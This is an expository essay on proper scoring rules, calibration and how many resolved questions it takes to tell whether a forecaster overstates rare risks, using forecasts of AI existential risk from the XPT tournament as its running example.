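# Scoring rules, sample size and the detection of bias in forecasts of AI existential risk

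## How probability forecasts are scored, and the dispute over AI extinction risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently strip humanity of control over its future. Researchers, executives and practised forecasters have estimated its probability, and their estimates differ by factors of ten, a hundred and sometimes more. One way to decide whose estimates to trust is to score each person's past forecasts against known outcomes. This practice began in weather forecasting and has a well-developed mathematical theory. How much it can help with AI risk depends on what the scores measure and how many questions it takes for the better forecaster to get the better score.

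*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the term P(doom), short for "probability of doom", as suddenly mainstream. It quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high estimates.

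### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The dispute is clearest in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts and superforecasters. The experts worked in fields that bear on existential risk, such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. The superforecasters had earned that label through high accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run questions.

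Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons over four stages, in exchanges with a team, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasons. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers could not wait for the outcome before paying, so they instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

The AI questions covered two outcomes. A catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or cut the population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

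| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People usually quote the figures for extinction by 2100, where the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio is 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. The superforecasters' 2030 figure is 0.0001%, or one in a million.

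Forecasters disagreed partly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and partly about whether it could kill nearly everyone if it did. Those who gave low probabilities argued that killing nearly everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to hunt them down. They also noted that 5,000 survivors are enough for the question to resolve as "no". Those who gave high probabilities replied that there are many possible routes to extinction (engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, technologies nobody has thought of yet) and that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. Different views on when advanced AI will arrive do not explain the whole gap. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. The superforecasters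 who answered put extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts at 6%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and if the risk of embarrassing feedback on their accuracy fell as the questions reached further into the future. The strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, which fits that explanation.

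Neither the experts nor the superforecasters were a random sample. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, which has long taken AI risk seriously. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% figure is therefore the median forecast of 29 people who were willing to spend months debating existential risk.

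Newer forecasts vary just as widely. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put the catastrophe question to another panel of experts. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. In September the institute collected forecasts from four leading AI models. Their median for 2100 was 12.3%, and their individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The experts' forecasts also depended heavily on how fast they assumed AI would progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median for catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

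Forecasters' track records could help settle the dispute, since argument has not. The XPT has begun to supply them, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on the first 38 questions to resolve.

### The Brier score and the log score

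A resolved question is a forecasting question whose outcome we know, so we can score the forecasts on it. Two scores are widely used for yes-or-no questions.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

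The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so closer to zero is better. It is often easier to drop the minus sign and use a log penalty instead. The penalty has no upper limit. Anyone who gives an event a probability of zero and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty, which later forecasts cannot offset. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes the football prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at York has run since 2010. After the 2014 World Cup the department switched from the Brier score to the log score, and players who gambled on the last few matches began to get final scores of minus infinity.

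For events of ordinary probability the choice between the two scores seldom matters much. For very unlikely events they behave quite differently, as a calculation for forecasts of 1% and of one in a million shows:

| Forecast | Log penalty if the event happens | Log penalty if it does not | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |
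| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000000000001 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1% and another gives it one in a million. If the event happens, both do terribly on the Brier score, and their scores differ by only 0.02. This gap is small because the Brier score depends on the difference between the probabilities, and both are close to zero. The log score depends on their ratio, which is 10,000, so the second forecaster does worse by the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 9.2. If the event does not happen, the forecaster who said 1% does slightly worse, by 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.01 on the log score.

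### What makes a scoring rule proper

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. They are also strictly proper, a term Gneiting and Raftery (2005) use in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* for rules under which no other report does equally well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits a 1956 paper by John McCarthy with the first general description of every proper rule for questions with finitely many outcomes.

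Scoring forecasters by the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, is improper because it can reward them for misreporting their beliefs. Someone who believes an event has a 3% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.058. If they say 0% instead, they expect 0.03 × 1, or 0.03. Under that rule, everyone who thinks an event less likely than not should report zero, so the scores could not distinguish someone who believed 3% from someone who believed one in a million. With squared distance, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe.

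A prize can restore the incentive to misreport probabilities. MacKay points out that if only the winner of a tournament gets anything, players in second or third place do better to exaggerate their probabilities towards the end and hope for luck. The leader has the opposite incentive. When MacKay led the first York tournament with a few games to go, he replaced his calculated probabilities with much more cautious ones to protect his lead.

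The word "expected" is also ambiguous. The average can be taken over the forecaster's beliefs, in which case propriety means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misreporting those beliefs, or over the true probabilities, in which case it means that nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who reports the truth. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) defines propriety in terms of the true distribution, and adds that propriety formally guarantees honest forecasting only in the rare case where the forecaster knows that distribution. The average over the true probabilities is the one that matters for judging track records.

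### The expected score gap

The expected score gap measures how much a wrong forecast worsens a forecaster's score. It is the average difference per question between two forecasters' scores, calculated using the true probabilities. For an event with true probability p, we compare a forecaster who reports p with one who reports q.

The second forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the expected score of a perfect forecaster, who knows the probability but still cannot know whether the event will happen. The second forecaster's expected score is therefore higher by (q − p)², the squared error in the probability.

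For the log score the gap is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In words: for each of the two outcomes, take the logarithm of the ratio between its true probability and the probability the forecaster gave it, weight that by how often the outcome occurs, and add the results. The sum is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

If the truth is 1% and the forecast is one in a million, the gap is 0.0001 on the Brier score and 0.082 on the log score. If the truth is one in a million and the forecast is 1%, the Brier gap is the same 0.0001, but the log gap falls to 0.010. So on the log score it costs about eight times as much to understate this risk as to overstate it. (It would be a mistake to compare 0.082 with 0.0001 and conclude that the log score is hundreds of times more sensitive. The two scores have different units, and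 log scores also vary far more from one question to the next.)

Usually neither forecaster is exactly right, and the difference between their average scores then depends on how far each forecast is from the true probability. Proper scoring rules measure that distance differently, so they can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose we had many independent questions like the one about extinction by 2100, and one forecaster always gave the experts' 3% while another always gave the superforecasters' 0.38%. On the Brier score, the lower forecast does better on average if the true probability is below 1.69%, the midpoint of the two. On the log score, it does better only below about 1.27%. If the true probability were 1.5%, the lower forecast would do better on average on the Brier score and the higher one on the log score, however many questions we had.

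### Calibration, and two kinds of forecaster

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. MacKay, who calls calibration "reliability", as meteorologists do, shows that an average Brier score splits into three parts: how unpredictable the events were overall, how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and how far the forecasts were from calibration.

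Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 90% on 20 days, of which 18 are wet, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 are wet. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.12, because the forecasts help distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Checking calibration requires grouping forecasts into bins. MacKay's illustration uses five, the lowest running from 0% to 20%, so forecasts of 1% and one in a million would fall into the same bin. Such a chart can show that a forecaster is well calibrated, but not whether this holds within the range of probabilities disputed in the debate over AI extinction.

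A conservative forecaster avoids very low probabilities, perhaps never going below 1%, and so may overstate rare risks. An aggressive forecaster is willing to give very low probabilities, and so may understate those risks. Either forecaster could be the more accurate one. In the XPT, the superforecasters were the more aggressive group on AI, especially for 2030.

A conservative habit may not reflect a considered view of the risk. The XPT's organisers also surveyed the public, and found that people who answered extinction questions in odds ("one in so many") gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. Replying to a reader's comment on the announcement, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee guessed that it was weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already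 had views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That seems plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would be as large as most of the disagreements in the XPT.

### Right on average

A proper rule puts the more accurate forecaster first only in expectation. An actual record is finite, and luck can reverse the order.

MacKay works out how often a worse forecaster outscores a better one by luck in a simple case where every event has a true probability of 50%. One forecaster knows this and always says 50%, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. The other always says 60%, and scores 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it does not, for an expected average of 0.26, which is 0.01 worse per question. But the forecaster who says 60% gets the better score whenever more than 55% of the events occur. This happens by chance about 16% of the time over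 100 questions and about 2% of the time over 400.

Real tournaments are often closer than that. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 per match. His rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before we can be confident the best forecaster won, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

In these examples both outcomes occur often, so every question gives some information about who is better. Suppose instead that the true probability is 1%, and that one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred the event does not happen, and the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of 10,000 does better by 0.01 on the log score. In the remaining case the forecaster who was right does better by 9.2. On average the correct forecast scores 0.082 better, as it must under a proper rule, but that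 advantage comes entirely from the one case in a hundred in which the event happens.

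## How many questions it takes to expose a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Never going below 1% barely worsens a forecaster's score on any one question, so it should take many questions for the habit to show up in their scores. In the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor estimate how many. Suppose forecaster A puts existential risk from AI at 1%, forecaster B puts it at one in a million, and A has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that A's record is no reason to prefer A's number, because A might be slightly better than B on everyday events, which make up nearly all of the record, and still overestimate tail risks (those with very low probability) by orders of magnitude.

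To show how hard this can be to detect from a record, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, forecasting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows and reports the true probability of every event. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probability is 0.2%, for example, F says 0.2% and G says 1%. G's only fault is this conservatism, so F is the better forecaster by construction.

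F and G forecast different sets of events. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, for a 95% chance that F gets the better average score. They concede that one can quibble with the assumptions, but conclude that a systematic overestimate of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

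These figures come from a footnote calculation that tracks only orders of magnitude. Redoing it with the constants included shows that its largest number has nothing to do with rare events.

### If they answer different questions

Call the floor e, so e = 0.01, and take the log score first. On a question whose true probability p is below the floor, F reports p and G reports e. The expected score gap in F's favour is then very nearly

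p ln(p/e) + (e − p).

The first term is negative because the event sometimes happens, and F then loses to G, who gave it the higher probability. The second term is F's average gain from the times the event doesn't happen. Over all values of p between 0 and e, the first term averages −e/4 and the second e/2, so F leads by e/4, or 0.0025 per question, on these questions. But only one question in a hundred falls below the floor, and F and G tie in expectation on the rest, so F's lead over the whole record is e²/4, or 0.000025 per question.

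On the Brier score, the expected gap between F and G on a question below the floor is (e − p)², which averages e²/3. Multiplying by e, the share of questions below the floor, gives F a lead of e³/3, or about 0.00000033 per question. F's average Brier score would be 0.1666667 and G's 0.1666670.

We have to detect these leads despite the noise in the scores. Let x be the probability that F gave to the outcome that happened. If the true probabilities are spread evenly, x has a density of 2x, because likely outcomes happen more often than unlikely ones. The log penalty, −ln x, then averages 1/2, and its square also averages 1/2, so its variance is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, makes the same assumption about the true probabilities and finds an average penalty of 0.501 for a perfect forecaster.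 For the Brier score, the average is 1/6 and the average square is 1/15, so the variance is 1/15 − 1/36 = 7/180, or about 0.039. Narayanan and Kapoor use a variance of 0.1 for both rules, which lies between the two exact values.

G's scores vary almost exactly as much as F's. If each forecaster answers N questions, the difference between their averages has a variance of 2σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of a single score. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the expected gap g must be 1.645 standard deviations wide. (That number, z, is the point below which 95% of a normal distribution lies.) Solving for N gives

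N = 2z²σ²/g².

With the log score this is 2 × 2.71 × 0.25 / 0.000025², or about 2.2 billion questions for each forecaster. With the Brier score it is about 1.9 trillion. If e is the floor, the formulas are 8z²/e⁴ for the log score and 0.7z²/e⁶ for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor keep only the powers of e, which gives them a hundred million and a trillion. Their first figure is too low by a factor of about 20 and their second by a factor of two. Neither error matters much in an argument about orders of magnitude, and both understate their case.

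A single log score has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 20,000 times F's average lead. Nearly all of that variation comes from ordinary questions, with true probabilities of 30% or 80%, on which F and G would have given identical answers if both had been asked. F may simply have been asked about several likely events that then failed to happen. Giving G a different set of equally hard questions would barely help, because under either rule only about a seventh of the variance comes from differences in difficulty, and the rest comes from luck in how the questions turn out.

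### If they answer the same questions

If F and G answer the same questions, we can compare their scores on each one. Statisticians call this a paired comparison, and a comparison of averages on separate questions an unpaired one. On 99 questions out of 100, F and G give the same forecast, so the difference between their scores is zero whatever the outcome, and these questions add no noise to the comparison.

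F and G score differently only on events with a true probability below 1%. If an event with a true probability of 0.2% does not happen, F does better by 0.008 on the log score and by about 0.0001 on the Brier score. If it does happen, G does better by 1.6 on the log score and 0.016 on the Brier score. These differences are the only evidence in a paired comparison and also its only source of noise.

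The variance of a difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. When two forecasters do well and badly on the same questions, the covariance is large and removes much of the noise. People who test language models rely on this too. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing, or comparing models question by question, because it adds precision without extra data. The noise would vanish if two models' scores were perfectly correlated, but the gains are usually modest. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), two models' scores are only loosely related, and pairing cuts the variance by a third. In the extreme case of F and G, the log scores have a correlation of 0.99995, so pairing divides the variance by 20,000.

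We can get that figure from a formula for the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores, which MacKay sets out in the course of asking whether the winner of a tournament was skilled or lucky. If two people forecast q and q′ on an event with true probability p, the difference between their scores has a variance of

4p(1 − p)(q′ − q)².

The variance thus depends on how far apart the two forecasts are and is zero where they agree. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) proves a more general result that also covers the log score. For the log score, the variance is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the forecasts' log odds, where the log odds of a probability q are ln(q/(1 − q)).

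For F and G, we average these expressions over the questions below the floor and multiply by e, the share of such questions. The variance of the difference is then about e²/4 for the log score and e⁴/3 for the Brier score. Pairing changes only the noise, so the expected gaps are the same as before. The number of questions needed is now z² times the variance of the difference, divided by the square of the gap. For the log score that is 4z²/e², or about 108,000 questions, and for the Brier score it is 3z²/e², or about 81,000.

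| | Log score, different questions | Brier score, different questions | Log score, same questions | Brier score, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F's expected lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance of the difference, per question | 0.5 | 0.078 | 0.000025 | 0.0000000033 |
| Formula for the number of questions | 8z²/e⁴ | 0.7z²/e⁶ | 4z²/e² | 3z²/e² |
| Questions needed from each forecaster | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion | 108,000 | 81,000 |
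| Of these, true probability below 1% | 22 million | 19 billion | 1,080 | 810 |
| Of those, events expected to happen | 108,000 | 95 million | 5.4 | 4.1 |

So when both forecasters answer the same questions, the requirement falls by a factor of 20,000 on the log score and about 23 million on the Brier score. About 107,000 of the remaining 108,000 questions have true probabilities above 1% and contribute nothing, so a tournament made up entirely of questions below 1% would need only about 1,080. About five of those would resolve yes, and the next section explains why that small count matters so much. Because the number of events matters, *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) plots the score difference between two forecasts against the number of earthquakes observed.

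The number of questions needed is still sensitive to the floor, though far less than before. On the log score, it would take about 4,300 shared questions to expose a forecaster who never goes below 5%, and 10.8 million to expose one who never goes below 0.1%.

### Why the Brier score catches up

When forecasters answer different questions, exposing one who never goes below 1% takes nearly 900 times as many questions with the Brier score as with the log score. It takes slightly fewer with the Brier score when they all answer the same questions. This second result seems odd because the Brier score hardly distinguishes one small probability from another, as the previous section showed.

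F's lead is 75 times smaller on the Brier score than on the log score. In an unpaired comparison, this greatly increases the number of questions needed, because the noise comes from ordinary questions, on which Brier scores vary only about two and a half times less than log scores. In a paired comparison, the noise comes from the same rare-event questions as the lead, so it is also much smaller on the Brier score. The standard deviation of the difference is 0.005 on the log score and 0.000058 on the Brier score, which is 87 times smaller. Because the noise shrinks by more than the lead, a paired comparison needs no more questions with the Brier score than with the log score.

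The Brier score has a slight advantage when F is right (81,000 questions against 108,000), but the log score is better at catching the more dangerous mistake, which is giving a risk too low a probability. Suppose G is right, so every event to which F gives less than 1% really has a probability of 1%. For G to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, we would then need about 216,000 shared questions on the log score and 325,000 on the Brier score. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) cites a classical result by Neyman and Pearson, from 1933, that the log score is the best at telling a wrong distribution from the right one.

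### Ordinary differences in skill

The same formula explains why people can identify good forecasters at all. The number of questions needed depends on how large the noise on one question is relative to the expected gap. For MacKay's forecaster who says 60% when the truth is always 50%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, ten times the gap. Noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it equals the gap after 100 questions and half the gap after 400. These ratios give the 16% and 2% chances of a lucky win in the previous section. For F and G, the noise on a single question is about 200 times the gap on the log score and 173 times on the Brier score, so the better forecaster needs hundreds of times as many questions to reach the same confidence.

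Even ordinary differences between forecasters are hard to detect in a record of normal length. The players in MacKay's World Cup tournament all forecast the same matches, so their scores were paired. MacKay narrowly beat a colleague who just submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds. Less than 0.1 points separated the top 15 to 20 players, and MacKay reckons one could rank them confidently only to within three to five places either way.

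*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* reports similar results for the log score. The author set a perfect forecaster against others whose log odds contained random errors, and repeated each contest a thousand times. The noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of tournaments with 50 questions. A forecaster half as noisy, who missed the true probability by 6.5 percentage points on average, won about 24%. After 100 shared questions, a standard significance test detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

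Paired comparisons work well with longer records. Lai and colleagues compared US National Weather Service forecasts of rain in Queens, New York, issued at different lead times for the same days, over about 660 days. Forecasts made two days ahead had a Brier score 0.021 worse than those made one day ahead, with a 95% margin of error of 0.010. The gap between six and seven days ahead was 0.007 with the same margin of error, which is too small to show that the extra day made any difference.

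The variance formula requires the true probabilities, which neither Lai and colleagues nor MacKay knew. For these comparisons they replaced p(1 − p) with its maximum, 1/4. That is a sensible precaution for forecasts of football and rain, but a bad one for rare events. Below 1%, p(1 − p) is at most about a twenty-fifth of that maximum, and if we used the maximum for F and G, the Brier requirement would rise from 81,000 questions to about 8 million. This substitution can therefore make scoring rare-event forecasts seem more difficult than it is.

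### How far to trust the figure of 100,000

The normal approximation is rough when the result depends on only five events, though it is safe when billions of questions contribute to the noise. F gains a little on each of a thousand questions where the event doesn't happen and loses a lot on each of the five where it does, so the distribution of F's lead is lopsided. We can avoid the approximation by treating the number of events below the floor as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare events. For the log score, this gives F a 93% chance of being ahead after 108,000 questions instead of 95%, and it takes about 136,000 questions to reach 95%.

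For much shorter records the approximation fails altogether, and F is more likely to be ahead than it implies. If F is right, F has about a 96% chance of being ahead after only 400 shared questions. Around four of those questions will have been below 1%, probably none of the four events will have happened, and F will have scored slightly better than G on each. Narayanan and Kapoor's criterion, read literally, is then already satisfied. But if G is right and each of the four events had a probability of 1%, they would still probably not have happened, and F would have been ahead about 94% of the time. F's lead after 400 questions is therefore almost worthless as evidence, since F would very likely be ahead in either case. If F is right, F's chance of being ahead drops to about 81% at around 14,000 questions, as a few of the events do happen, before it climbs back to 95% as the record grows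 further.

So 108,000 is better read as the number of questions at which the expected lead clearly exceeds the noise. Researchers planning an experiment usually set a stricter standard, with both a small chance of a false alarm and a good chance of detecting a real difference. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the conventional 5% and 80% for these two chances when calculating how many questions a benchmark for AI forecasters needs. By that standard, F and G would have to share about 247,000 questions on the log score, or 185,000 on the Brier score.

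All these figures also assume the questions are independent. If the outcomes are positively correlated, a given number of questions provides less information.

### Forecasters who also disagree about ordinary questions

Unlike any two real forecasters, F and G agree perfectly about everything above 1%. This simplification matters more than anything in the previous subsection.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark compares AI forecasters with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, so its comparisons are paired. They assume that a forecaster typically differs from the market price by 15 percentage points on events with a probability of about 50%. It then takes about 350 questions to detect a true edge of 0.02 in Brier score over the market, about 1,400 to detect an edge of 0.01, and about 5,600 to detect one of 0.005. By the same formula, detecting F's edge of 0.00000033 would take more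 than a trillion questions. Pairing hardly reduces the noise here because the two forecasters disagree so much about ordinary events.

Much smaller disagreements have the same effect. Suppose F and G both make random errors on questions above 1%, are equally accurate there on average, and typically differ by 0.1 in log odds. On a question near 50%, this is a difference of 2.5 percentage points, which most people would regard as agreement. The number of shared questions needed to expose G's floor then rises from 108,000 to about 7 million on the log score, and from 81,000 to about 7 billion on the Brier score. The two rules again differ greatly because the noise again comes from ordinary questions, on which the Brier score is nearly as variable as the log score.

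To test whether someone overstates rare risks, we can leave out the ordinary questions and compare the two forecasters only on questions where at least one of them gave a probability of 1% or less. This selection is legitimate because it depends only on the forecasts, which both people made before the outcome was known. Choosing questions by outcome, for instance by looking only at disasters that happened, would invalidate the comparison. With the ordinary questions removed, the number needed falls back to roughly a thousand questions below 1%, and more if the forecasters' estimates of those small probabilities contain errors.

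An overall average score is therefore a poor way to detect G's fault, even when everyone answers the same questions. It works well for the kind of difference described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system. If one forecaster is always 1% closer to the outcome than another, comparing them question by question will reveal it, while separate confidence intervals for their two averages will probably overlap. That advantage is small but present on every question. G's fault affects only one question in 100, so ordinary disagreements easily hide it.

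### What survives of the original claim

Narayanan and Kapoor stipulated that F and G forecast different events, and under that condition their conclusion holds by a wide margin. The condition is plausible, since an AI researcher with a good record on AI progress and a superforecaster with a good record on elections may have answered hardly any of the same questions. Comparing their average scores would then be an unpaired comparison. MacKay discusses attempts to adjust scores for the difficulty of the questions and concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments on different events.

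But nobody has to compare forecasters that way, and the main forecasting platforms mostly don't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a "Peer score", the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Good Judgment Open's main measure of accuracy is a Brier score relative to the crowd's, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The figure of a trillion does not apply to these relative scores.

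Most people will never answer anywhere near 108,000 forecasting questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* includes its author's recollections of taking part in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. In that project, it took about 100 questions over nine months to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. At that rate, 108,000 questions would take about 800 years. Asking only about events with probabilities below 1% would cut this to about eight years, but someone would have to find a thousand suitable events that resolve in time.

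Human records also have a limitation that more questions cannot fix. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. A forecaster who believes a risk is one in a million, as the median superforecaster in the XPT did about human extinction from AI by 2030, has to enter 0.1% there, the same as someone who believes 0.1%. The platform's records could eventually show whether someone's 1% should have been 0.1%, but they cannot distinguish forecasters who believe 0.1% from those who believe one in a million.

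AI forecasters, by contrast, can answer hundreds of thousands of questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) counts more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket alone, and compares models by the difference in their Brier scores on shared questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and resolves forecasting questions automatically. A paired test with 100,000 questions is therefore feasible, although many of Polymarket's questions concern the same events, so they are not independent. Current tests are much smaller. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* uses 3,000 questions. If the true probabilities in that sample were spread evenly, as in the thought experiment, about 30 questions would have a true probability below 1%, and there would be only about a 14% chance that any of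 those 30 events had happened.

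## Why the number of rare events that happen sets the limit

When an event doesn't happen, the gap between two forecasters' scores changes by an amount that anyone could have worked out in advance. Suppose forecaster A says 1% on every question and forecaster B says one in a million. On the log score, each question that passes without an event moves B ahead by 0.01, and each event moves A ahead by 9.2. After N questions and X events, A's total lead is

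9.2X − 0.01(N − X).

We know N and both forecasts before anything happens, so we learn only X, the number of events, from the outcomes. Any rule that scores each question separately gives an expression of this form. On the Brier score, for example, the two numbers are 0.02 and 0.0001. The choice of rule determines only how frequent events must be for A to lead, which is about one in 917 questions on the log score and one in 200 on the Brier score. Under any strictly proper rule, this break-even rate lies between the two forecasts.

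### A test with earthquakes

Francesco Serafini of the University of Edinburgh and four colleagues make this argument in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, and use it to calculate how often a comparison of two forecasts reaches a verdict. Seismologists divide a region into cells and forecast, for each cell, the probability of at least one earthquake above a given size. In the paper's simplest example there are 10,000 independent cells, all with the same true probability. One forecast is 0.001 for every cell and the other is a third of that. (A probability of 0.001 is comparable to the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila, in Italy, in the days before one struck.)

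Serafini and colleagues use the number of earthquakes to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. They prefer a forecast only if the whole interval lies on that forecast's side of the break-even rate.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes needed to prefer 0.001 | 13 or more | 12 or more |
| Earthquakes needed to prefer a third of that | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| If 0.001 is right: chance of preferring it | 21% | 30% |
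| If 0.001 is right: chance of no decision | 79% | 70% |
| If the lower forecast is right: chance of preferring it | 15% | 15% |
| If the lower forecast is right: chance of no decision | 85% | 85% |

The test rarely favors the wrong forecast. If 0.001 is right, it favors the lower forecast about once in 2,000 attempts. But a test on 10,000 cells is usually inconclusive, because they contain only about ten earthquakes if the higher forecast is right and about three if the lower one is. The two scoring rules give different results only when exactly 12 earthquakes happen.

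After 10,000 cells, the higher forecast leads under either rule if there have been at least seven earthquakes. By a Poisson calculation, the higher forecast would lead 87% of the time if it were right, and the lower forecast would lead 95% of the time if it were right. The leader is therefore probably the better forecaster, but the result would seldom pass a conventional test. With fewer than about 5,500 cells, the lower forecast could not pass this test even if there were no earthquakes.

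Real forecasts give different cells different probabilities, so it can matter which events happen as well as how many. Serafini and colleagues also study a five-year earthquake forecast for Italy with 8,993 cells, and compare it with copies in which they multiply every probability by the same factor. Under the log score, the number of earthquakes still determines almost all of the difference in score between the forecast and a copy, because each earthquake changes that difference by nearly the same amount, the logarithm of the factor. Under the Brier score, the change is proportional to the cell's probability, so an earthquake in a high-probability cell counts for more than one in a low-probability cell.

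### The same limit for other kinds of tail forecast

Raphael Coelho, an independent researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) for forecasts that are not yes-or-no probabilities: prediction intervals, extreme quantiles and expected shortfall. A 99% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome 99% of the time. An extreme quantile is a level that the outcome should rarely pass, such as a loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in 40. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds that level.

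Suppose two forecasters each issue a 99% interval for tomorrow's electricity price. The usual score is the width of the interval plus a large penalty if the price falls outside it. When the price falls inside both intervals, the scores differ only by the difference in widths, which was known when the forecasts were issued. The outcome therefore adds information only on days when the price falls outside at least one interval. For forecasts of quantiles and expected shortfall, Coelho calls the corresponding days "exceedances" and shows that their number is the effective sample size. If a bank's 97.5% loss forecasts are accurate, the 250 trading days that regulators use to check them contain about six exceedances.

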